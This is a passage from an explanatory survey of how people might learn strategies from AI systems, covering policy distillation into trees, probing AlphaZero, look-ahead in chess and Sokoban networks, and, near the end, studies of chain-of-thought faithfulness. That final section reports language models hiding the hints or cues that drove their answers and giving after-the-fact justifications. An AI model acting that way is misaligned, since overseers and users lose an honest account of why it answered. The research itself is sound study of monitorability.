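Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a distillation method called VIPER. It works like this:

1. Run the trained network and record every situation it meets, along with the action it takes.
2. Give each situation a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
3. Draw a training set in which situations with more weight appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it.
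4. Let the tree act. Record the situations it meets and the action the network would have taken in each.
5. Add these to the collection and repeat from step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that never came up while the network was in control. Similarly, a learner driver who has only watched an instructor stay in lane hasn't seen how to recover after drifting out of it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that imitators did worse on control tasks if they trained only on situations the expert had met.

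The weight of a situation *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it first has to take action *a*. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. Suppose a player earns a point for every second that a pole stays balanced on a moving cart. While the pole is upright, the worst action might lower the expected total from 150 to 149, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to tip, the worst action might lower it from 150 to 5. The weight is then 145, and the tree trains on that situation 145 times as often.

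Counting how often the tree and the network agree isn't enough to judge the tree, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. In simplified form, a walker starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize, the left end itself has nothing, and the right end has a slightly smaller prize. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A walker who always goes left agrees with the expert at every step except the one at the door and wins nothing, while one who always goes right wins nearly as much as the expert despite almost never agreeing with it.

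The researchers tested VIPER on the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The tree received measurements such as the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image. It had 769 nodes (384 questions and 385 endpoints) and matched the network's perfect score of 21.

Trees are also easier to check than networks. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in play. But a program for checking logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen where the paddle would move back and forth and might miss the ball. To fix this, the researchers added a question at the top of the tree, and could then prove that the tree never loses.

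### Size and fidelity

A smaller tree is easier to read but usually imitates the network less well. Bastani and colleagues measured how large a tree had to be to reach a given score in Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A VIPER tree needs six times as many nodes to gain the last point, so someone who wanted to learn from a tree might prefer the one that scores 20.

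The tree size needed also varies greatly between tasks. A tree with a single question kept the pole perfectly balanced. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes reached 96 percent of the network's score.

Later researchers have questioned parts of this result. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that weighting made little difference to how well a tree of a given size played the original version of Pong.

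The 2024 study also showed how much a tree's performance depends on the kinds of tests it can use. Its trees could test the difference between two measurements, such as how far the ball was above the paddle. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari video games. Trees that could use only one measurement per test performed far worse, even with many nodes. Testing differences made the trees smaller without making them harder to read, because people can easily understand a distance. But even the better trees failed to control two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops.

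*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with a tree of up to 1,024 endpoints and cuts it down. Its most successful method removes the least-used branches, then runs the policy again. If the score falls too far, the method puts branches back, because a rarely used branch may still prevent a disaster.

In a spacecraft-landing task, the full tree reached 90 percent of the network's score. A tree with 116 endpoints reached only 52 percent, while one with 32 reached 78 percent, but results varied so much between attempts that the smaller tree's higher score may be partly chance. On the half-cheetah, even the full tree reached only 56 percent of the network's score, whereas the 2024 study reported that far smaller trees matched the network. How well a tree can imitate a network on this task evidently depends on details of the method as well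 as the tree's size.

### Searching for a program directly

Programmatic reinforcement learning searches directly for a short program that performs well, instead of producing a large tree and then cutting it. Good programs are hard to find because changing one line can ruin a program, whereas a small change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour only a little, so training can improve it gradually. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2018 that networks outperformed an early method for building such programs even at balancing a pole.

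The search is easier if people supply useful building blocks. Ai and colleagues built MIPlain, a program that learns rules for noughts and crosses from play. They gave it the legal moves, a test for whether someone has won, and a way to count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain learned that a player can win in two moves by making a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none.

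The idea of a pair saves a lot of work. Suppose five squares are empty. To find a forced win without the idea, a player has to consider 5 moves, 4 replies to each and 3 further moves, or 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 lines of play. With it, the player only has to count pairs on the 5 boards that the first move can produce. But MIPlain got this idea from its designers, and the most useful idea for a superhuman strategy may be one that no designer knows.

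A short program can also be easy to follow but hard to understand. The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues includes a policy for a car at the bottom of a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight out. The program calculates three sums from the car's position and speed, one for each possible action, and takes the action with the largest sum. Anyone with a calculator could follow these steps without understanding why they work.

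Working through the sums for the bottom of the valley shows that the program pushes left if the car is already rolling left at more than about an eighth of its top speed, and otherwise nearly always pushes right. As on a playground swing, pushing in the direction of motion makes the car go higher each time. The program contains only numbers, so a person has to supply this explanation.

Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 distilled policies and found that no type was best on every task. Small networks tended to score best on simple control tasks, and trees on Atari games. Because studies with people are expensive, they used a program's length and the time it takes to choose an action as proxies for how hard it is to read. Neither measure would distinguish the three sums from the advice about the swing.

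### Whether people perform better with a machine's rules

Donald Michie's ultra-strong grade requires a machine to teach people something they would not have learned from the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported the first experimental demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They gave a set of facts about an invented chemistry to 43 cognitive science students who all knew some logic programming. The hidden relation between substances had the same structure as "grandparent", but the students weren't told this.

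The researchers asked 22 of the students to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test, which rose to 5.24 after they saw a rule that a machine had learned. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the machine's rule without first looking for one, averaged 4.33. The explanatory effect, which compares that score with the first group's unaided average, is (4.33 − 1.76)/7, or about 0.37. The difference is large, at roughly 1.15 standard deviations. But the students were classifying substances, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn a strategy this way.

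In another experiment, the same researchers found that a short rule can be harder to understand than a long one. They showed 78 students rules for family relationships without saying which relationships they defined. The rule for "great-grandparent" took up to eight lines, and 54 students identified it. The rule for "ancestor" took only four, but it refers to itself, since an ancestor is either a parent or the parent of an ancestor. Only 32 students identified it. They answered an average of 5.75 of 7 questions about it correctly, compared with 3.08 for students who named it wrongly. The ancestor rule always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the difficulty.

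Ai and colleagues then tested MIPlain's rules on people playing the Island Game, the disguised version of noughts and crosses. They focused on 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were close to average, and divided them randomly into two groups of 29. Everyone answered 15 questions, studied nine examples and then answered 15 more. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

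| Position | MIPlain's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Helped (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make one pair so that, after the opponent blocks it, you can win in two | Harmed (*p* = 0.005) |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

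Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule harms people's performance if it is too complex to learn, and doesn't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly. They estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to process. For example, a noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. Making a single move counts as 34, because the person has to process the old board, the new one and the move between them.

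The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since the player still has to look for a winning square. The rule for winning in two moves does save effort, because the player can count pairs instead of looking ahead. The rule for winning in three moves has seven parts in full, but the online participants could rarely describe more than two of them. They may have remembered part of the rule and applied it wrongly.

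This account is plausible, but the researchers used the same experiment to estimate how much people could learn and to test the account. Their three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also showed no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the school pupils.

One possible remedy is to teach a complex rule in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues describe this approach in the trial where people rediscovered merge sort. Participants received a sequence of explanations translated from a machine's program.

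### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts had to write templates to turn each program into plain English. In 2025 Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work instead. They taught a strategy for finding a single fault with as few tests as possible, which is to choose the test that comes closest to dividing the possible locations in half. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them evenly always leaves four, while a test that separates one from the other seven usually leaves seven. The study scored tests by how much information they provide, so the even split earns 1 and the uneven one about 0.54.

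Three language models rated the new explanations above the templates from the earlier trials. But several highly rated explanations contained a serious error because they ignored how the circuit was connected, so human experts made the final selection.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Forty of them studied examples without an explanation, 62 received explanations from the language models and 42 received short ones written by experts. All of them trained on electrical circuits and then answered five questions each about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three settings (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

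The researchers also looked at the 56 people who had done better on the first question. In the circuit task, those with expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than those who studied alone, and 0.97 higher than those with explanations from language models. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over self-study even in this group. The advantage of expert explanations justifies another trial but is not firm evidence, because the analysis was exploratory, a single question determined who was in the group, and the corrected *p*-values were only just below 0.05.

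The expert explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in this trial and might explain the strategy better. Researchers would have to test people again to find out, because the judges' ratings didn't predict what people learned.

### Teaching a policy by demonstration

People can also learn a policy by watching it in action. Suppose a robot taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. A viewer can infer that the penalty for crossing the mud is larger than the penalty for two extra steps, and use this to predict the taxi's route on a new map, which they couldn't do by only remembering the original route.

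In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of a taxi and a robot that could ride a skateboard. After watching demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route in new situations. Another group also explained their predictions, and a third had to explain and correct a wrong route. The teaching method had no significant effect on how many routes people predicted correctly, either immediately (*p* = 0.528) or a day or so later (*p* = 0.873).

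Narayan suggests that giving explanations and correcting errors helped people remember the policy, since these two groups improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse. But only 30 people returned for the second test, and the difference in improvement wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.590). Narayan also found that people who reasoned about costs and rewards generally predicted the robot's behavior better than those who tried to copy what they had seen. This fits the taxi example, though only two people mainly copied.

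Earlier studies by Lee and others had more participants and clearer results. According to Narayan, people in those studies predicted the robots' behavior better when the demonstrations gradually got harder and when people got feedback on their answers. Even then, their understanding of complicated policies seemed to reach a limit.

### What makes a rule usable

A rule is usable only if applying it takes a person less effort than solving the problem unaided, counting time and attention as well as the number of steps. A player using one of VIPER's trees for Pong would have to answer up to 16 questions before every movement of the paddle, which is far harder than watching the ball. The 769-node tree is therefore useless as advice, even though it plays perfectly.

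Even a correct explanation can hinder people who have to act quickly. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which people played Minecraft with a computer-controlled partner. Novices did better when they saw short statements of what the partner was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. In their own experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha had 38 people play a fast cooking game with a trained partner. Text or spoken messages about the partner's current task, such as fetching an onion, didn't significantly improve the teams' performance.

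A more complicated rule can be worth using when the problem is harder to solve unaided. The 11 rules for checkmate with bishop and knight take effort to learn and apply, but the alternative is to search for a win that may be 33 moves away. People can't match a superhuman strategy unaided, so even a rule that took an hour per move could be worthwhile in correspondence chess. The main question is then whether people can learn the rule, as with the explanation of how to win in three moves.

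Researchers could measure this limit by distilling one strong policy into trees of several sizes, teaching each tree to a different group, and comparing these groups with people who had only studied the policy's games. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of endpoints in a tree, and they call for studies with people to find out which measures reflect human understanding.

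## Reading the strategy inside the network

A decision tree that imitates a network may choose the same moves by a different method. To find out how the network itself chooses moves, researchers study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a position and passes to the next layer. Unlike the network's weights, the activations change with the position. If a pattern of activations represents an idea, people might be able to isolate the pattern, test whether the network relies on it, and learn the idea.

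### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Researchers can make one by blurring a small patch of the image, measuring how much the output changes, and repeating this for every patch.

In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. One network's saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by mirroring the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side. The bright pattern should have moved with it, but it didn't, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too.

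In the maze game Amidar, the map highlighted the score on the screen. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The network played worse to differing degrees, so it did depend on the score, but the maps looked much the same each time. In another test, enemies close to the player seemed brighter to people watching the game, but measurements showed almost no relationship between brightness and distance.

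An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing networks that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and only three had more direct experimental evidence behind them. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses to test. Even an accurate map would teach a chess player little, because the player could learn that a move depended on a certain rook without learning what the rook was for.

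### Probing for human concepts

A probe is a simple formula for predicting a concept from a network's activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games, represents the concepts that chess players use.

Suppose the concept is having both bishops. A program labels many positions with a 1 if the player has both and a 0 otherwise. The researchers run the positions through the network, record the activations *z* at one layer, and fit weights *w* so that the sum

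*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

predicts the label as well as possible. They don't change the network itself. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. The formula has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces. For the same reason, the researchers compared each probe with one trained on the raw board and one trained on an untrained network.

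The probes tested for the parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function and 116 concepts that the researchers defined. They could at least partly reconstruct many of these, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps and then emerged quickly. The probes typically stopped improving around the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The later layers may be choosing a move or computing something the probes didn't test for.

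McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of these that the probe rated more favourably for White than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The activations apparently already reflected the capture, while Stockfish's formula didn't.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

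### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probing can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

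They represent a concept as a concept vector, a list of numbers with one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Since nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, the researchers used AlphaZero's own search:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. A gap of that size means that the stronger version should score about 61 percent against the weaker one.
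2. Run the tree search and record the line AlphaZero chose, along with lines it rejected as clearly worse.
3. Require a vector **v** that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻, where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations in the chosen and rejected lines. If the plan is to avoid something, reverse the inequality.
4. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, take the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its numbers.

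Minimising the L1 norm tends to set most of the vector's numbers to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. Suppose a layer has three activations. In one comparison the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by 2, 0 and −1, and in another by 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 point higher, which rules out a vector of zeros. The vector (0.25, 0.5, −0.5) meets this condition in both comparisons and has an L1 norm of 1.25. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also meets it, with a norm of only 0.5, so the first activation is enough to separate the lines.

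Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represents. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it was learning more than general chess skill. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

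The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of building blocks from each group's activations. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set, using the same number of blocks. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's blocks gave the smaller error for every number of blocks they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original ones. But the filter only compares games, so a concept that passes may be one that grandmasters understand but that rarely comes up in their play.

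### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but without a description of the concept. Finally, they solved four new puzzles per concept. Each grandmaster therefore saw 24 to 32 different puzzles, or 36 to 48 counting repeats.

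| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 percent, or 7 of 16 puzzles. The 2025 version lists 7 of 15 but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which is consistent only with a total of 16.

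One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The benefit of this detour appears only a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. The trade works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

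Knowing that last comparison is a sign of understanding, but it explains only one of the puzzles the concept is supposed to cover. In another, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn directly in front of its king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may have learned something from the examples that nobody has yet put into words.

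Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The 2025 version leaves the preprint's example of an unlearned concept out of its main text. It also withholds the grandmasters' individual answers to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't tell where their reasoning went wrong. Each phase had four puzzles, so a decline may be due to bad luck on one of them. The researchers also suggest that some puzzles were harder than others and that players may have overthought them. One grandmaster described an idea as hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

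All five of these concepts had passed the first filter, so a grandmaster won't necessarily learn a concept that a network can. The student network went through its examples dozens of times, while the grandmasters had limited time with four examples per concept. Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might lead to deeper insights. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

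With so few puzzles, a player whose ability stayed the same would still typically score about 20 percentage points higher or lower on a second set of 12 by luck. The second and third grandmasters improved by about that much. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, which is harder to attribute to luck. The 2025 version reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But for any results that fit the published counts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported figure would suggest, though the average could still be more than two standard errors above zero.

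A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who weren't taught the concepts. The researchers did make such a comparison for the student network, using random positions from AlphaZero's games. According to the 2025 version, the examples may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though this is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. That version describes the study as a proof of concept. A better trial would show half the players AlphaZero's lines from random positions instead.

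The puzzles also measured whether players chose AlphaZero's move, which they could do without understanding the plan behind it. And because the researchers had discarded concepts that a network couldn't learn from examples, the results are weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. But they show that people can sometimes find a teachable idea in a network's activations without knowing in advance what to look for.

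### Networks that look ahead without a search

AlphaZero looks ahead using tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a network can also look ahead without search, in a single pass, rather than relying only on familiar patterns. The paper studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built along the same lines as AlphaZero, with its search switched off.

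In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that only recognised patterns might learn that such knight moves tend to be good. If Leela's network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn. Researchers can test this because the network keeps separate activations for each square.

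In the first test, activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations of a single square from the altered version into the original, and measured the effect on the correct move. In a middle layer, replacing the activations of the square where White's second move would land was equivalent, on average, to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

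The second test cut links in a part of the network where 4,096 of them carry information between pairs of squares. One of these links often carries information from the destination of White's second move back to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that link had an effect at least as large as lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

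A probe also predicted White's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network. A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, but the two interventions show that this network uses what the probe found.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so their result applies to difficult tactical positions. They followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't work out the exact procedure the network uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this depends heavily on the position.

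Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a plan in a network's activations that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level. These apparently wasted moves give it extra steps of computation before it has to commit to a push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used interventions on another program that plays Sokoban to confirm that such plans affect its behaviour.

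In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the procedure. The network has a set of activations for each direction, laid out like a map of the level. A high value in the "right" map means a box on that square will be pushed right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

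A person could carry out this procedure with a pencil and predict what adding a wall would do. Computer scientists already knew the method, which they call bidirectional search, so the researchers had words for it when they found it in the network. They still describe their account of the network as partial.

### What look-ahead leaves unexplained

Knowing that a network looks ahead isn't enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to Leela's policy network. This method converts the activations after each layer into move probabilities, which shows what the network would play if the remaining layers did nothing. In one puzzle, the network's preferred move changed across the layers from a queen move to a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice.

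In other puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria. When they repeated their tests on the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was working normally. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. The researchers measured which features of a position each layer's preferred moves would improve, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety. When they altered the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Caution is probably sensible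 in most games but wrong in puzzles, because the winning move there is often a sacrifice.

Someone who had read only the look-ahead research would therefore wrongly expect the network to play the checkmate. The result also shows that a network can compute the right answer and still give a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the network implements its caution, and they ran their causal tests on only one network. With its full search and enough time, Leela finds the forgotten moves.

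Look-ahead also doesn't explain why one resulting position is better than another when neither is checkmate. Nate Morse thought Shin Jinseo fell short of KataGo in that kind of judgement. Researchers have been able to trace mostly the parts of a network's play that strong human players already share. They can detect some of the concepts a network uses to judge positions, but they can't yet say how it weighs them.

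### Whether stronger networks use stranger concepts

Chris Olah, a researcher known for his work on reading neural networks, conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because their concepts get clearer. He expected them to become harder to understand again beyond that level, as their concepts became increasingly alien.

AlphaZero's training offers some support. McGrath and colleagues found that probes got better at recovering Stockfish's score for threats as AlphaZero improved, then got worse as it became stronger still. Late in training, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to recover from the later layers. But these scores come from hand-written formulas that only approximate what people mean by a threat. AlphaZero might have moved from a crude formula towards a better version of the same idea, which a grandmaster would recognise.

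The chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied also contained fewer recognisable human concepts in its deeper layers. That finding compares layers of one network, while Olah's conjecture is about weaker and stronger networks. Deeper layers may be harder to read simply because they are closer to the choice of move.

Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions in AlphaZero's activations across different games. In a late layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 percent. This suggests that AlphaZero's play involves something human play lacks, but a direction isn't necessarily an idea, and a few extra directions could matter a great deal. The examples they describe mostly combine familiar ideas in ways that contradict the usual principles, so they are only mildly strange.

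Researchers could test the conjecture by training a series of networks from beginner to superhuman strength and measuring how well human concepts explain each network's choice of moves. They would also have to try teaching people whatever those concepts don't explain, because a grandmaster might be able to learn a concept from four examples even if no existing formula captures it.

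## The system's own explanation, and whether to act on it

AlphaZero can't answer questions about its play, so people have to work out its reasons. A language model can answer questions, and many models also write out their reasoning before answering. If a superintelligent system did this well, people might learn its strategies just by asking.

But an explanation can be sound without being faithful. It is sound if it gives a correct reason why the strategy works, and faithful if it reports what led the system to choose it. Suppose a haulage firm asks a model which depot to close. The model recommends the northern one and gives the reason that it is the farthest from the firm's customers. The firm checks the distances and costs and finds that this is a good reason. If the model picked that depot only because the manager had complained about it in the same message, the explanation would be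 sound but unfaithful.

If closing the depot saves money, the firm may not care whether the model's stated reason was the real basis for its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the firm asks again. If most of the customers moved north, the manager would expect a different answer based on the stated reason, but the model might still name whichever depot the manager dislikes. Faithfulness also matters when nobody can check whether a reason is sound, because people then have little to go on except the model's account of how it reached its answer.

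A mathematical proof can be sound even when it is unclear how it was found. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its solutions to 372 open problems.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the remark probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

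In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged it 39.7 percent of the time and the most faithful one 89.9 percent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025. These figures are approximate because it isn't always clear what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

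The figures also depend on which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time.

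Models also acknowledge influences less often when those influences are harder for the user to see. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on cues about someone's preferences. All of them acknowledged a cue less often when it arrived through a tool, such as a search, than when the user wrote it. They also acknowledged it less often when they had to infer the preference. Neither of the two changes tried in the instructions reliably closed these gaps.

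Unfaithful reasoning occurs without planted hints too. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second 126 times out of 200, in one case arguing that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

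Either argument might persuade someone who saw only one of the questions. The worst model tested contradicted itself systematically on 13 percent of pairs, and the best did so on only two pairs. The order of the question may have changed which facts a model recalled. But Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that some of the arguments were justifications for an answer that was already likely.

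*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A person who hears a colleague's guess, works through the problem and comes to agree might not mention the colleague, yet their account of the problem could still be accurate, if incomplete. The paper also points out that the tests can err in the opposite direction, because a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no effect.

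A more important limitation is that most hints are easy to use. If a remark gives away the answer, the model doesn't need to write anything down to follow it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with complex ones that took reasoning to use. All 11 models sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, but this mostly disappeared with complex hints. The clear exception was one model that still followed complex hints without mentioning them 17 percentage points more often than chance agreement would explain.

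If a model can work out a difficult strategy only by writing down the intermediate steps, people who want to learn the strategy will usually find those steps in the text. But models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

People can also test an explanation by changing the facts it depends on. The haulage firm could remove the manager's complaint from the message and ask the system again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used such experiments to test explanations of models' behaviour. It found that tools for reading a small model's activations predicted the results no better than reading the conversation did, even when the conversation included the model's reasoning.

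### Training a model to be easy to check

If developers reward a model only for correct answers, its explanations can get worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school mathematics. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

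Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

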